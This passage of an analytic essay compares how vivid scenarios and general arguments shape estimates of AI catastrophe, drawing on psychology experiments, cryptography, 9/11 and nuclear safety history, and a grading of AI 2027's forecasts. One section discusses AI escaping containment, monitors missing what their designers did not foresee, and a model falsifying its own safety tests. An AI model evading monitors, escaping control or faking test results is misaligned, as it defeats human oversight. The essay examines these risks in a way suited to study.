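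If, say, the missing branches normally accounted for 30 of the 100 cases, the second group should have moved those 30 cases to "all other problems". But Fischhoff and colleagues found that people were "quite insensitive" to what the tree left out and attributed too many of the failures to the causes it listed.

In *Where Is the Fault in Fault-Trees*, Russo and Kolzow (1994) tested three possible explanations. People may fail to think of the missing causes (availability), they may be unsure which branch a cause belongs to (ambiguity), or they may trust whoever drew the tree to have included everything important (credibility). Such trust could also be a problem for official lists of AI risks. For example, a busy reader of the EU's code of practice might assume that its four compulsory risks cover nearly all the danger.

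Fischhoff and colleagues also found that adding detail to the whole tree, or to some of its branches, had only small effects, but dividing one branch into two made that type of failure seem more important. If people think about AI risks the same way, ten more pages about an engineered virus could affect their judgment less than listing engineered viruses and engineered bacteria as two dangers.

General arguments don't list the routes to catastrophe. Support theory predicts that people who consider only a broad description, such as "AI systems take control", will tend to give it a lower probability than people who see a list of routes. A set of scenarios can also lead readers to overlook the routes it leaves out. A disaster with no single cause, which Barak calls a "hot mess", would be especially easy to underestimate because it is hard to picture.

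These findings don't show that the lower estimate is correct. A mechanic who gives more weight to fuel faults after seeing the full fault tree may be correcting an oversight, and the same could be true of someone who worries more about AI after reading a list of ways it could cause a catastrophe. Tetlock's experts clearly overestimated, because their probabilities added up to more than 100%. Someone who estimates only the probability of catastrophe can't detect an overestimate this way, because they have no total to check.

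### Vivid thoughts that changed little

If vividness strongly affects judgment, people who picture themselves in a disaster should see it as a greater risk than people who think about it abstractly. Bø and Wolff (2019), in *A Terrible Future*, tested this prediction with 277 participants in Norway, after publicly registering their hypotheses and methods. They randomly divided the participants into four groups:

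- 65 people imagined sitting in a restaurant on a future holiday abroad and hearing explosions and shooting nearby.
- 77 people imagined that the same thing had happened on a past holiday.
- 80 people thought in general terms about three examples of terror attacks that could occur abroad.
- 55 people did no exercise.

Everyone then rated the risk of six types of attack abroad, such as bombings and hijackings, on a scale from 1 to 7. The exercise made people's thoughts more vivid, with vividness ratings averaging about 5.6 out of 7 in the two restaurant groups and 4.5 in the group that thought abstractly. But perceived risk was highest in the abstract group, at 3.05. It averaged 2.67 in the future-attack group, 2.58 in the past-attack group and 2.64 among people who did no exercise. The differences between the four groups were not statistically significant (*p* = 0.06).

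If the abstract group's higher average wasn't due to chance, support theory might explain it, because that group thought of three attacks while each restaurant group pictured one. Bø and Wolff suggest another reason vividness made no difference: news coverage has already given people clear images of terrorism. Imagining a less familiar danger might have more effect.

*I Can See Clearly Now* (Bø and Wolff, 2020) reports a second registered experiment on whether imagining a disaster affects how people judge its risk. The 170 participants considered more frequent floods and more extreme temperatures. Half imagined personal experiences, such as driving on a flooded road or swimming in a lake full of dangerous bacteria. The others thought in general terms about how often such conditions might occur. Again there was no effect. Those who imagined experiences rated their personal risk from floods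 at 4.75 out of 7 on average, and the others rated it at 4.89. For extreme temperatures, the averages were 6.16 and 6.07.

This was a weaker test than the first. The two groups' vividness ratings differed by only about a third of a point. Bø and Wolff had expected floods to be harder to imagine than extreme temperatures, but participants found them equally hard, so the experiment couldn't show whether imagining an unfamiliar danger has a different effect. Participants also rated the risk of climate change in general at about 6.5 out of 7, which left little room for an increase.

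Neither experiment measured probability directly. The terrorism questions were about "risk", which can mean how likely an attack is, how bad it would be, or both. The climate questions were about how risky it would be *if* participants experienced floods or extreme temperatures, which mostly concerns severity. In a pilot survey of tourists in Bergen, people who found an event easier to imagine tended to judge it more likely, with a correlation of 0.44. But the correlation doesn't show that imagining an event makes it seem more likely, because people may find likely events easier to imagine.

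Bø and Wolff planned both experiments to detect a medium-sized effect, so they could have missed a small one. Their results count against assuming that a vivid story will always have a large effect on its readers, but they don't refute Carroll's results. Tetlock's experts considered many outcomes in detail instead of picturing one scene, and that difference may matter.

### What happens when the subject is AI

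In *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?*, Field (2025) surveyed 111 people with professional experience or graduate training in machine learning. Participants rated their agreement with nine statements, read one of four randomly assigned texts, and rated the statements again. One text was from *Situational Awareness*, in which the former OpenAI researcher Leopold Aschenbrenner presents a vivid scenario of the near future. Another was an argument about alignment by the computer scientist Stuart Russell. The other two were an essay by the technologist Bill Joy, mostly about the dangers of other technologies, and a WIRED article about AI that mentioned neither superhuman AI nor extinction.

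After reading, people were slightly more concerned on average, but Field found no significant difference between the texts' effects. Readers rated Russell's argument the most favourably. One participant dismissed the text they read as "just the usual dramatic narrativization of events", and others objected to extrapolating from past trends.

Only 87 people continued past the reading stage. If they were evenly divided, each text had about 22 readers, and a simple comparison of two groups that size would usually detect only a large difference. Field's comparison of answers before and after reading makes smaller effects somewhat easier to detect, but a moderate one could still have gone unnoticed. The texts also differed in author, subject and argument as well as vividness. The nine statements, such as "Catastrophic risks from advanced AI are generally overstated", measured agreement rather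 than probability. Field suggests that experts have worldviews that are hard to change, which may be true, but a small experiment with no significant result is weak evidence for it.

In March 2026, Kestin and Soares surveyed people who came to hear Soares speak at Harvard about *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (*Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event*, 2026). Soares spoke for about 13 minutes, Kestin questioned him and raised counterarguments for about 35, and then the audience asked questions. Participants estimated the probability that AI would cause human extinction or similarly severe and permanent disempowerment, assuming that companies could develop it largely unimpeded.

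Of the 89 people who answered both before and after, 29 raised their estimates, 6 lowered them and 54 didn't change. The median rose from 50% to 70%, but this exaggerates the shift because participants chose from seven broad ranges and the median moved by only one. The average rose by about 6 percentage points. Among the 15 people who had previously heard only a little about the subject, 9 raised their estimates and nobody lowered them. None of the 10 who called themselves experts raised their estimates, and 2 lowered them.

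There was no control group, such as people who attended a talk on another subject or heard a speaker argue that the danger was small. Some participants may have given higher estimates because they had just spent an hour hearing about the danger and knew what the speaker believed. The audience had also chosen to attend a talk with an alarming title, and the speaker and the moderator ran the survey. Still, participants heard a talk and a discussion rather than a detailed scenario, so whatever raised their estimates, a story like Clymer's evidently wasn't necessary.

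*The As-If Machine* (Ashkinaze, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) reports two experiments in which people used AI to write stories about a scenario affecting their own lives. Participants described their circumstances, and the system wrote the opening of the story and suggested phrases while they continued it for six or seven minutes. In one experiment, with 1,007 participants, the story was about waiting 14 months for a specialist because of cuts to science funding. In the other, with 894 participants, it was about a cyberattack on satellites that disrupted everyday life. Ashkinaze and colleagues randomly assigned some participants to read an expert's story instead, and others to use the system to write about something unrelated, such as meeting a celebrity.

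Writing a personal story made both dangers feel closer than reading the expert's story did, by 0.36 standard deviations for science funding and 0.38 for satellites. The effect on policy attitudes was less consistent. Support for protecting satellites rose by 0.54 standard deviations compared with the expert's story, which would put the average writer above roughly 70% of the readers. Support for science funding rose by only 0.16 and was not significantly higher than after unrelated writing. Ashkinaze and colleagues suggest that people's opinions about science funding were already more settled.

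Details also made the stories less believable to some participants. The 14-month wait helped some people imagine the effect of the cuts, but others found it unbelievable. One person called the satellite story "a bit too doomsday to be believable". Some participants said their stories described the disruption to their own lives without explaining how cybersecurity policy could prevent it. A vivid AI scenario could have the same weakness if it describes the collapse in detail but includes little about the decisions that led to it.

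### Whether anyone's judgment improved

The satellite experiment is good evidence that a personal scenario can persuade people to support a policy. It doesn't show that AI scenarios have the same effect on beliefs about extinction, because the stories were about other dangers and the researchers didn't ask how likely the events were. The Harvard survey suggests that a talk can raise people's estimates, especially if the subject is new to them. Field's experiment doesn't settle whether a vivid text persuades experts more than an argument does.

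None of these studies can show whether people's beliefs became more accurate. Newcomers at Harvard may have raised their estimates because they had learned something important, or because they knew too little to answer the speaker's arguments. Participants also became more confident on average, which we would expect in either case. The likelihood ratio of 3,734 to 1 that Kestin and Soares report measures the evidence on whether the audience's answers tended to move upwards, not on whether AI is dangerous.

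The committee problem had a correct answer, and Tetlock could compare his experts' totals with 100%. Nobody knows the correct probability of an AI catastrophe, so researchers would have to test accuracy on other questions. They could choose 200 events that might happen within a year, such as particular cyberattacks or new laws, and randomly give forecasters either the question alone or the question with a detailed scenario. After a year, they could see which forecasts were more accurate. Plenty of the events would need to have happened, because if almost none did, anything that lowered people's estimates would look like an improvement.

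Even a clear result might not apply to extinction, which has no past cases to correct people's impressions. In the meantime, readers can write down a probability before and after reading a scenario. If their estimate rises from 10% to 20%, they should be able to name the fact or reasoning step that justifies the change. If the takeover has only become easier to picture, 10% is still the better estimate.

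## The record in security and nuclear safety

Nobody can check an estimate of AI catastrophe against the right answer. But security planners and nuclear engineers have used general worst-case assumptions and detailed scenarios for decades, and in many cases we know the results.

### The attacker who reads everything

Cryptographers long ago stopped designing encryption systems around guesses about who will eavesdrop and where. In 1883 the linguist Auguste Kerckhoffs argued that a military cipher should stay safe even if the enemy knew exactly how it worked, as long as the key was secret. A century later, Danny Dolev and Andrew Yao described an attacker who can read, block, alter and forge every message on a network, and whose only limits are not having the keys and not being able to break the encryption itself.

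The assumption is useful because a message may cross a café's wifi and a dozen strangers' machines, and a system that withstands this attacker also withstands any weaker one. Defending against this attacker also takes little computation. A 128-bit key has about 3.4 × 10³⁸ possible values, so someone testing a trillion a second would need about five billion billion years to try half of them, while a phone that has the key decrypts the message almost instantly.

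Modern definitions of security turn the assumption into a game. The attacker chooses two messages, receives the encryption of one of them picked at random, and guesses which it was. The attacker's advantage is

$$\left|P(\text{correct guess}) - \tfrac{1}{2}\right|$$

and the system is secure if no attacker with a realistic amount of computing power can raise this noticeably above zero. In a stricter version, from the early 1990s, the attacker can also ask for the decryption of any other message. This could look excessive, since companies don't decrypt messages for strangers.

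In 1998 Daniel Bleichenbacher showed that a web server's reply to an encrypted message revealed whether the decrypted contents had the right format. An attacker who had recorded someone's encrypted session could send the server about a million altered versions of one message, note which ones it rejected, and work out the secret that protected the session. The stricter definition of security, which assumes that attackers can have messages of their choice decrypted, already covered this attack, although nobody had to foresee the error messages to write it. This case is probably the best evidence in this field for arguing without a scenario.

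### What the model left out

Paul Kocher found a weakness of a different kind in 1996. In a simple implementation of RSA, a widely used encryption method, a computer works through the secret key one bit at a time, and does an extra multiplication whenever the bit is 1. How long the multiplication takes depends on the message. An attacker can time the decryption of many known messages and then recover the key like this:

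1. Guess the next bit of the key.
2. Calculate how long that step would have taken for each message if the guess were right.
3. Subtract those times from the measured totals.
4. See whether the remaining times vary less from message to message. If they do, the guess was probably right.

If 500 steps remain and each contributes one unit of variance to the total, subtracting the correct times for one step leaves 499 units. Subtracting times for a step that never happened adds a unit instead, for a total of 501. The difference is small, but it is detectable over thousands of messages.

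Kocher's attack on RSA used the time taken by computations with the key, and didn't break the underlying mathematics. The usual models described what an attacker could read and send, but left out how long computations took. One defence is to multiply each message by a random number before using the key and remove the number's effect afterwards, so that the attacker can no longer predict the times. Engineers needed a specific account of the attack to know they should do this.

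A proof can also cover less than its readers think. In 1994 Mihir Bellare and Phillip Rogaway published OAEP, a way of scrambling a message before encrypting it, with a proof that many people took to cover a stricter definition of security than it did. The proof relied on the idea that attackers could not construct a valid encrypted message without already knowing its contents, so they would learn nothing from having it decrypted. But it covered only attackers who start from scratch. Victor Shoup pointed out in 2001 that an attacker who has intercepted someone else's encrypted message might be able to alter it into a new valid one without knowing what either says. He showed that the standard kind of proof could not rule this out for every encryption function.

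Other cryptographers soon proved that OAEP was secure when combined with RSA, its main use. So the gap hadn't put anyone in danger, but for seven years people had trusted the system for a reason that didn't hold. Also in 2001, James Manger showed that a careless implementation of OAEP could, through its error responses, reveal an encrypted message to an attacker who sent it about a thousand messages.

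Neal Koblitz and Alfred Menezes used the OAEP case in *Another Look at "Provable Security"*, which they first circulated in 2004. They argued that the language of theorems and proofs often misleads people about how safe a system is. Some proofs show that anyone who broke a system could also solve a famous hard problem, and Koblitz and Menezes complained that such a proof can be correct yet guarantee almost nothing. Suppose the proof turns an attack into a solution that takes 2⁴⁰ times as long, and the best known solution takes 2⁸⁰ steps. The proof then guarantees only that an attack needs 2⁴⁰ steps, about a trillion, which an ordinary computer can do in minutes.

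Oded Goldreich replied in *On Post-Modern Cryptography* (2006) that they had misunderstood what theoretical research contributes. The OAEP case also gives him some support, because Shoup found the gap by reading a proof closely, and another proof settled the matter. An informal claim that OAEP "seems fine" would have given Shoup nothing precise to check. Still, neither proof would have helped against Manger's attack, because it used something neither covered.

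### Replacing algorithms before they fail

Cryptographers also plan for the possibility that their current methods will be broken. In 1994 Peter Shor showed that a large enough quantum computer could break the main public-key methods, which let strangers communicate securely without first sharing a secret key. The US standards agency NIST began looking for replacements in 2016, although nobody knew when such a computer would exist, and published its first post-quantum standards in 2024.

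Anthropic (2026) and OpenAI said in a joint statement on 5 December that each had found mathematical weaknesses in some of the internet's cryptography while testing unreleased AI models. The weaknesses had been in the algorithms from the start. NIST's new standards use different mathematics and don't share them. Both companies had planned to finish switching to the new standards several years from now, but moved the deadline up to the first half of 2027. Eight large technology companies had backed the US government's call for a faster switch three days earlier, in Anthropic's *Joint statement on transition to post-quantum cryptography* (2026).

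The planners had prepared for a quantum computer, but their preparations proved useful against a different threat. Anyone who had refused to pay for new algorithms until given a date for the quantum computer would now have nothing to switch to. This is a real but incomplete success for the general argument that any algorithm might fail. The companies haven't named the affected algorithms or published their methods, and most of the switching is still to come. New algorithms also can't protect old messages, because an attacker who intercepted them could have stored them to decrypt later.

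The replacements could also fail. In 2022 two researchers broke SIKE, a candidate for a later NIST standard, in about an hour on an ordinary computer. Anthropic's *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude* (2026) reports that Claude Mythos Preview helped weaken HAWK, a signature scheme designed to resist quantum computers, and find a new attack on a shortened version of the common cipher AES. Neither result affected any system in use.

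*Some notes about Anthropic's new results* (2026) explains why such results can be hard to check. The HAWK attack takes a few hours against a weaker version of the scheme, so anyone can run the code and see whether it recovers the key. A computer can check a proof of a subtler speed-up, but experts still have to decide whether the theorem states what everyone thinks it states, and in the case of OAEP it did not.

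### How many flaws do attackers use?

Cryptographers consider an algorithm broken if it has a known weakness, even if no one has exploited it, but a company that maintains thousands of programs can't treat every flaw that way. *Deux fois plus de failles de sécurité recensées en 2026 qu'en 2025* (Loupia, 2026) reports that the security firm VulnCheck counted more than 100,000 newly recorded software flaws between January and mid-November 2026, over twice the total for 2025. VulnCheck says researchers found most of them with the help of AI.

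Attackers exploit far fewer software flaws than are published. In *State of Exploitation 1H-2026*, Garrity (2026) reported that VulnCheck newly listed 495 flaws as exploited in the first half of 2026. That was equal to 1.4% of the number of flaws published in the same months, down from a peak of 2.7% in late 2023.

Many of the 495 exploited flaws were from before 2026, and attackers will exploit some of the new ones later, so the 1.4% is not the share of 2026's flaws that attackers have used. A better guide to the new flaws is the number exploited within 31 days of publication, which was roughly 200. That is around 0.6% of the published flaws, since the 1.4% implies a total of about 35,000. The number exploited within 31 days has barely changed from 196 in the first half of 2024 and 194 in the first half of 2025, while the number of published flaws has risen sharply.

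Even the falling ratio may be weak evidence about attackers. Zero Day Clock, a public scoreboard of software flaws, does not calculate it, partly because more organisations can now register flaws. If a software company starts recording minor bugs that it used to fix quietly, the ratio falls without making anyone safer. There is also no complete list of attacks. Greig (2026), writing in The Record, reports that Google, which keeps a separate count, found 141 exploited flaws from January to August, more than the 127 it found in all of 2025.

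These figures are still a useful check on a general warning. In April 2026, Anthropic warned that AI that finds software flaws could help attackers hijack systems and steal data. Garrity traced 1,061 published flaws to AI-assisted discovery and found that attackers had used 14 of them, or 1.3%, a rate similar to that for flaws in general. He concluded that people had overhyped the danger relative to the evidence so far. But attackers were also getting faster, as the median time between a flaw's publication and the first evidence that they had used it fell from 120 days in 2025 to 80. Google's researchers think hackers may be using AI to work out from new patches which flaws they fix, which would harm anyone slow to install them.

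A count of flaws doesn't measure damage either, since one flaw can let an attacker into thousands of companies. Defenders therefore look at severity scores, which rate how much harm a flaw could do and how easily. The scores partly predict which flaws attackers will use. Zero Day Clock finds that attackers exploit about 270 of every 10,000 "critical" flaws within 90 days, and 92 of every 10,000 in the next category down. But there are so many more flaws rated below critical that they make up 61% of the ones attackers use, so a company that patched only critical flaws would leave most of the exploited ones open.

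### Did anyone imagine 11 September?

The 9/11 Commission, which investigated the attacks of 2001 for the US government, reported in 2004 that the most important failure was one of imagination. It didn't mean that nobody had thought of using an airliner as a weapon. Tom Clancy had put it in a novel, and the White House's counter-terrorism chief, Richard Clarke, had worried about it before the 1996 Olympics. The Commission's complaint was that nobody had made a routine of such thoughts. After Pearl Harbor, American analysts had developed a way of guarding against surprise attack:

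1. Imagine how an enemy might do it.
2. Work out what signs the preparations would leave.
3. Look for those signs.
4. Build defences against the most dangerous possibilities.

The Commission found that the government had never really tried this against terrorists.

Schneier disagrees, and in a column that Boing Boing quotes, he blames poor coordination and poor local control within the FBI, and some luck on the attackers' side. He thinks that paying science fiction writers to imagine more attacks makes people overestimate the danger, because the far-fetched ideas come last and are freshest in everyone's minds.

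The Commission's own report contains plenty of evidence for his view. The CIA knew in early 2000 that a future hijacker had a US visa, but didn't put him on a watchlist until August 2001. In July 2001 an FBI agent in Phoenix suggested checking flight schools for followers of Osama bin Laden, and headquarters did nothing about it before the attacks. In August, agents in Minneapolis arrested Zacarias Moussaoui, a flight student whose behaviour had alarmed his instructors, but headquarters didn't think there was enough evidence to seek a warrant to search his laptop. An exasperated supervisor in Minneapolis said he was trying to stop someone from flying a plane into the World Trade Center.

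At least one person in the FBI had imagined something very close to what happened. It made no difference, because the people who could have acted didn't believe it. Daly (2004), in *Assessing the Dynamic Terrorist Threat*, offers an explanation that fits this better than a lack of ideas. American agencies had followed al Qaeda for years, but many analysts seem to have underestimated either its hostility or its abilities. Someone who had judged al Qaeda's general aims and abilities correctly would have taken the Phoenix memo more seriously, even without a particular plot in mind.

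The Commission and Schneier may disagree less than they seem to. Step 2 of the Pearl Harbor method turns a story into a list of things to look for, which would have included "suspicious people learning to fly airliners". Schneier objects to stories that nobody turns into such a list. The leads look much clearer now than they did among thousands of others in 2001, so it is hard to say how much either remedy would have helped.

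### Choosing which threats to worry about

Planners who take imagined threats seriously soon have too many to address. The RAND paper *Emerging Threats and Security Planning* (Jackson and Frelinger, 2009) proposes that they first ask whether each new threat is a niche one, meaning that existing security work can deal with it. If it isn't, they would then ask how likely attackers are to carry it out successfully.

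A brainstorming session might produce a bomb hidden in a teddy bear and a swarm of cheap drones that fly over a stadium's fences. Airport scanners already look for explosives, whatever they are hidden in, so the teddy bear needs no separate programme. The drones get past the fences and bag searches, so the second question is whether an ordinary group could buy and fly them. If so, they rank above an attack that needs a physicist and a stolen reactor.

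This keeps planners from responding to every new idea while letting them learn from those that reveal a weakness. The ranking depends on knowing what attackers find difficult, which can change. For example, a subscription may be enough in 2026 for a plot that needed a skilled hacker in 2009. A related brief, *Consequence Prevention* (Jackson, 2008), recommends choosing a mix of measures that performs well across many possible futures, including some measures that limit the damage after an attack succeeds. Such a mix is less affected by errors in the ranking.

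### The worst accident and the likely one

Nuclear safety allows the most direct comparison, because the US government tried both approaches on the same question and then had an accident.

The Atomic Energy Commission's *Theoretical Possibilities and Consequences of Major Accidents in Large Nuclear Power Plants*, usually called WASH-740, estimated in 1957 that the worst possible accident at a typical reactor would cause up to 3,400 deaths, 43,000 injuries and $7 billion of damage. It assumed that the reactor suddenly lost its coolant and that the emergency cooling and the containment building both failed. An unpublished update in 1965 raised the estimates to 45,000 deaths and $17 billion, according to the Environment & Society Portal's *The Brookhaven Report (WASH-740)*.

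WASH-740 also called such an accident extremely unlikely. Wellock (2021), in *The origins of The Reactor Safety Study*, explains that this judgment came from a poll of experts, who suggested a probability of about one in a million per reactor per year. The Commission admitted that nobody would ever know the exact figure. The public remembered the deaths in the scenario, and Time magazine wrote that this example had probably turned more people against nuclear power than any other argument.

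Attempts to add a probability failed to produce consistent estimates. For the 1965 update, one contractor estimated at most one major accident per 500 years of reactor operation, which would allow two a year with 1,000 reactors. Another method put the probability between one in 100 million and one in 10 million billion. Later, the manufacturer General Electric claimed that the chance of a reactor failing to shut down when a routine fault required it was below one in 400 trillion. Independent experts estimated between one in 100 and one in 10,000.

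Assuming that backups fail independently can produce numbers like General Electric's. If three backup relays each fail independently once in 1,000 attempts, all three fail together once in a billion. But if one failure in 100 comes from a manufacturing defect that they share, all three fail together about once in 100,000 attempts, 10,000 times as often. A defect of that kind had already disabled the shutdown relays at a West German reactor.

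In 1972 the Atomic Energy Commission recruited Norman Rasmussen, an engineer at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, to estimate the risk of reactor accidents more rigorously. His study, WASH-1400, cost several million dollars and involved nearly 60 experts, who traced chains of failures through pumps, valves and power supplies, estimated how often each part failed, and added up the probabilities of the chains that led to an accident. They put the chance of a core melting at about one in 20,000 per reactor per year. They also found that small leaks, routine faults and human error contributed more to the risk than the sudden loss of coolant that regulators had concentrated on.

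The study appeared in 1975, and critics attacked it for poor data, calculation errors and misleading comparisons. Its summary, published by the NRC, said that other kinds of disaster were about 10,000 times as likely as nuclear plants to kill large numbers of people. In 1978 a review group under the physicist Harold Lewis said it couldn't tell whether the accident probabilities were too high or too low, but that the study had greatly understated their uncertainty. The reviewers liked the method and wanted regulators to use it more. In January 1979 the NRC withdrew its endorsement of the summary.

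Two months later, a routine fault stopped the flow of water to the steam generators at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania. A relief valve opened, as it should, but then stuck open. A light in the control room showed only that the signal to close the valve had been sent, so the operators thought it had closed. Another instrument led them to believe that the reactor had too much water, so they cut back the emergency cooling, and about half the core melted.

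| | WASH-740 (1957) | WASH-1400 (1975) | Three Mile Island (1979) |
|---|---|---|---|
| How it starts | Sudden loss of coolant | Many ways, with small leaks and routine faults prominent | Routine fault, then a valve stuck open |
| Emergency cooling | Fails | Fails in some chains, sometimes through human error | Worked until the operators cut it back |
| Containment | Fails | Fails in some chains | Held |
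| Early deaths | Up to 3,400 | Few in most chains | None |

The path-by-path study clearly gave better warning of what happened. Wellock credits it with identifying key weaknesses that led to the accident. It hadn't predicted this exact sequence, and the two reactors it analysed differed in design from the one in the accident, but a regulator who took its findings seriously would have given more attention to small leaks and confused operators.

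The accident fit the study's overall probability less well. American power reactors had run for roughly 500 reactor-years by then, so at the study's estimate of one in 20,000 per reactor-year, the chance that a core would already have melted was about 2.5%. The study generally allowed that its probabilities could be five times too low, which would raise this chance to about 12%. One accident can't show that the estimate was wrong, but it is consistent with the reviewers' suspicion that the uncertainty was larger than the study stated.

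Worst-case thinking has had some success here too. In the 1960s, General Electric proposed relying on very dependable emergency cooling and designing the containment on the assumption that the cooling would work. The regulators softened their rules but refused to relax the containment requirements in return. One of them, Clifford Beck, defended having "independent lines of defense which differ in nature and in objective". At Three Mile Island, a stuck valve and a misleading light led the operators to override the emergency cooling, but the containment kept nearly all the radioactive material inside. Building it had not required anyone to foresee that sequence of failures.

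The same kind of valve had stuck open in September 1977 at the Davis-Besse plant in Ohio, and the operators there also cut back the emergency cooling. But the reactor was running at low power, and they noticed the valve after about 20 minutes. An engineer at the manufacturer wrote memos warning that the same sequence could cause a serious accident at another plant. As with the Phoenix memo, the organisation didn't pass the warning on, and it never reached the operators at Three Mile Island.

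The NRC now combines calculated probabilities with engineers' judgment. Regulators kept requiring containment buildings and studied possible chains of failures to look for weak points.

### What carries over to AI

AI companies can copy the containment building most easily, by limiting what a system can reach. Such limits work against many routes to disaster, including ones that nobody has described. But a reactor doesn't search for cracks in its containment, whereas a capable AI system that is trying to get out is more like an attacker on a network. Cryptography can offer guarantees against such an attacker because the defender has a key that the attacker lacks. An AI company has no similar advantage over its own model, which has to read the data and use the tools to do its work. Even a monitor that reads everything the model writes protects only against what its designers thought to watch,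 as security models did before Kocher.

Path-by-path analysis is harder to transfer to AI, because Rasmussen's team had failure records for pumps and valves, and AI companies have no equivalent for some of the failures that matter. A company can measure how often its monitor misses a planted attack, but it has no failure rate for a model that hides its aims. Failures with a shared cause are also likely to be a bigger problem than in a reactor. If the model and its monitor come from the same training process, they may have the same blind spot, and multiplying their failure rates would repeat General Electric's mistake. Wellock notes that in the early 1960s, when data were scarce, engineers used fault trees only to compare one design with another. AI companies could reasonably do the same, without calculating a total probability.

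Officials already use stories to plan for AI. Brookings' *Rise of the futurists* (2020) calls this "futurethink", and recommends stating openly which ideas come from fiction, putting them into specific scenarios, and bringing in experts and existing threats. The Pearl Harbor method adds writing down the early signs and assigning someone to look for them, the step that mattered most in 2001. For a story like Clymer's, one sign would be a model falsifying the results of its own safety tests. A company that caught this once, in a minor experiment, would have a warning like the one at Davis-Besse, and would need to make sure other companies heard about it.

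The low rate at which attackers exploit software flaws is less reassuring about AI. That rate depends partly on the number of attackers, their time and their goals, all of which would change with AI systems that can attack on their own. Software defenders also get thousands of chances to learn. If a single loss of control over AI could be permanent, exploiting a small share of a large number of weaknesses would be enough to cause it.

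Cryptographers could bring their plans forward in December because they had spent ten years preparing a replacement. An AI developer that discovers a serious flaw in its training method has no tested replacement. For now, the nearest equivalent is to keep an older, weaker model ready and give the new model only jobs that the older one could still do.

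## The record of dated AI forecasts

Rasmussen's team could count failed valves, whereas AI forecasters have only a handful of dated scenarios to check. The early dates in those scenarios have now passed. The best known scenario is *AI 2027*, which Kokotajlo, Alexander and colleagues published on 3 April 2025. In it, a fictional company called OpenBrain automates its programming in early 2027 and has superintelligent AI by the end of the year. In one ending the AI takes control from humanity, and in a more hopeful one people slow down in time.

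The forecasters wrote AI 2027 one period at a time until they reached an ending, then discarded that draft and repeated the process. Their stated goal was predictive accuracy. They thought 2027 was the most likely single year for AI to match people at most intellectual work, but their median dates were somewhat later, so they expected events to unfold a little more slowly than in the story.

### The authors' own marks

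*Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* (February 2026), the AI Futures Project's review of its own forecasts, found that measured progress was at about 65% of the predicted pace and that most of the predictions without numbers were on pace.

| Prediction for 2025 | In the scenario | In reality |
|---|---|---|
| Best score on SWE-bench Verified, a test of fixing real software bugs, by mid-2025 | 85% | 74.5% |
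| Leading company's annualised revenue | $18 billion | About $20 billion |
| Leading company reaches a $500 billion valuation | June | October |
| Leading company's head start over its rivals | 3–9 months | 0–2 months |

The SWE-bench miss is worse than it looks because the best score was already 72% when the scenario came out. The team expected a gain of 13 points by mid-2025, and the actual gain was 2.5.

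For each measurable prediction, the team compared the actual speed of change with the speed in the scenario. A pace of 1 means on schedule, and 0.5 means half as fast. It then stretched the rest of the story to fit, counting from the scenario's start in spring 2025:

$$\text{new date} = 2025.25 + \frac{\text{date in the scenario} - 2025.25}{\text{pace}}$$

In the scenario, the jump from automated programming to superintelligence takes all of 2027. At 0.65 times the scenario's pace, it would run from late 2027 to mid-2029. The team also expected companies' computing power and staff to grow more slowly in future, so it estimated that the jump would run from mid-2028 to mid-2030.

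The 65% depends on the averaging method. Seven of the 15 measurable predictions were about computing power, which was mostly growing on schedule. Treating all 15 equally gives a mean of 75% and a median of 84%. The team preferred to average within each category first and then across categories, which gave between 58% and 66%. In a hypothetical case where the seven computing predictions were exactly on pace and the other eight ran at half pace, a plain average would be 73%, but an average across five categories, with computing as one of them, would be 60%.

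The team had a sensible reason for its choice. It was much less sure what companies would achieve with their computing power than how much they would have. But the choice affects the forecast date. At 84%, the jump to superintelligence would begin in spring 2027, about seven months earlier than at 65%.

People who mark their own forecast make many choices like this, and they can see which ones flatter them. Here the team used the less flattering figure as its headline and published a spreadsheet of its marks. Some other choices are more doubtful, such as which prediction to compare progress against. METR, an organisation that measures what AI systems can do, tracks the length of the programming tasks that AI completes 80% of the time, judged by how long they take a person. Progress on this measure was 1.04 times as fast as a typical run of the team's forecasting model predicted, but only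 0.66 times as fast as the curve the team showed readers in 2025, which contained an error.

Predictions without numbers are easier to grade generously. The AI Futures Project marked as correct a passage about companies writing documents to guide their models' behaviour, while admitting that companies already did this when the scenario came out. A reader of the grading objected that many of the "correct" passages were about Agent-1, OpenBrain's model at the end of 2025. According to the project's own graph, Agent-1 could handle tasks that take a person between a week and a month, which no real model could do.

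### How the marks changed during 2026

In August the AI Futures Project raised its estimate of AI progress to 70–90% of the predicted pace. Some of the rise may come from the team dropping its older predictions, including its inaccurate forecasts of mid-2025 benchmark scores. The team also reported some clear misses. In the scenario, China's government has merged the country's AI projects by mid-2026, but the team thought it would have heard if this had happened. The scenario also has OpenBrain able to protect itself from criminal hackers by then, but the team judged that Anthropic and OpenAI were not yet secure against AI agents. Its largest error was about public attention to AI, which had not risen at all in the survey it used.

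In November a different measure, how much AI itself was speeding up AI progress, moved ahead of the scenario. In *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) used METR's estimate that Anthropic was making AI progress about twice as fast as its historical rate, and METR's guess that AI was responsible for perhaps 80% of the acceleration. They calculated that AI alone was speeding up progress by a factor of 1.7, which was five months ahead of schedule. Three months earlier, the most aggressive version of their model had given that less than a 4% chance.

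This measure matters more than the average because the plot depends on AI accelerating AI research. But METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative, so outsiders can't check it. METR also said that much of this evidence had several plausible interpretations, and that it would not be surprised by any overall rate from 1.3 to 3 times the historical one. At the bottom of that range, AI would contribute a factor of about 1.2.

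The team's forecasts have moved a lot in response to news. By January 2026, Kokotajlo's median date for AI that could replace a company's programmers had slipped to late 2029. In April, *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (Kokotajlo, Lifland and Halstead, 2026) brought it forward to mid-2028 because coding agents had improved faster than expected. By November, the whole team thought that AI able to replace the best human researchers would probably arrive during 2027, unless people deliberately slowed down. Good forecasters change their minds, but such large moves in both directions within a year are a reason not to rely heavily on the latest date.

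### Outside graders

Most outsiders who have checked the predictions in *AI 2027* think it has done well, though they use different measures. *Checking in on AI-2027* (2025) found that nearly everything predicted for August 2025 had happened by the end of September. A reader pointed out that August was only about four months after publication, so a one-month delay meant progress was 20–25% slower than predicted.

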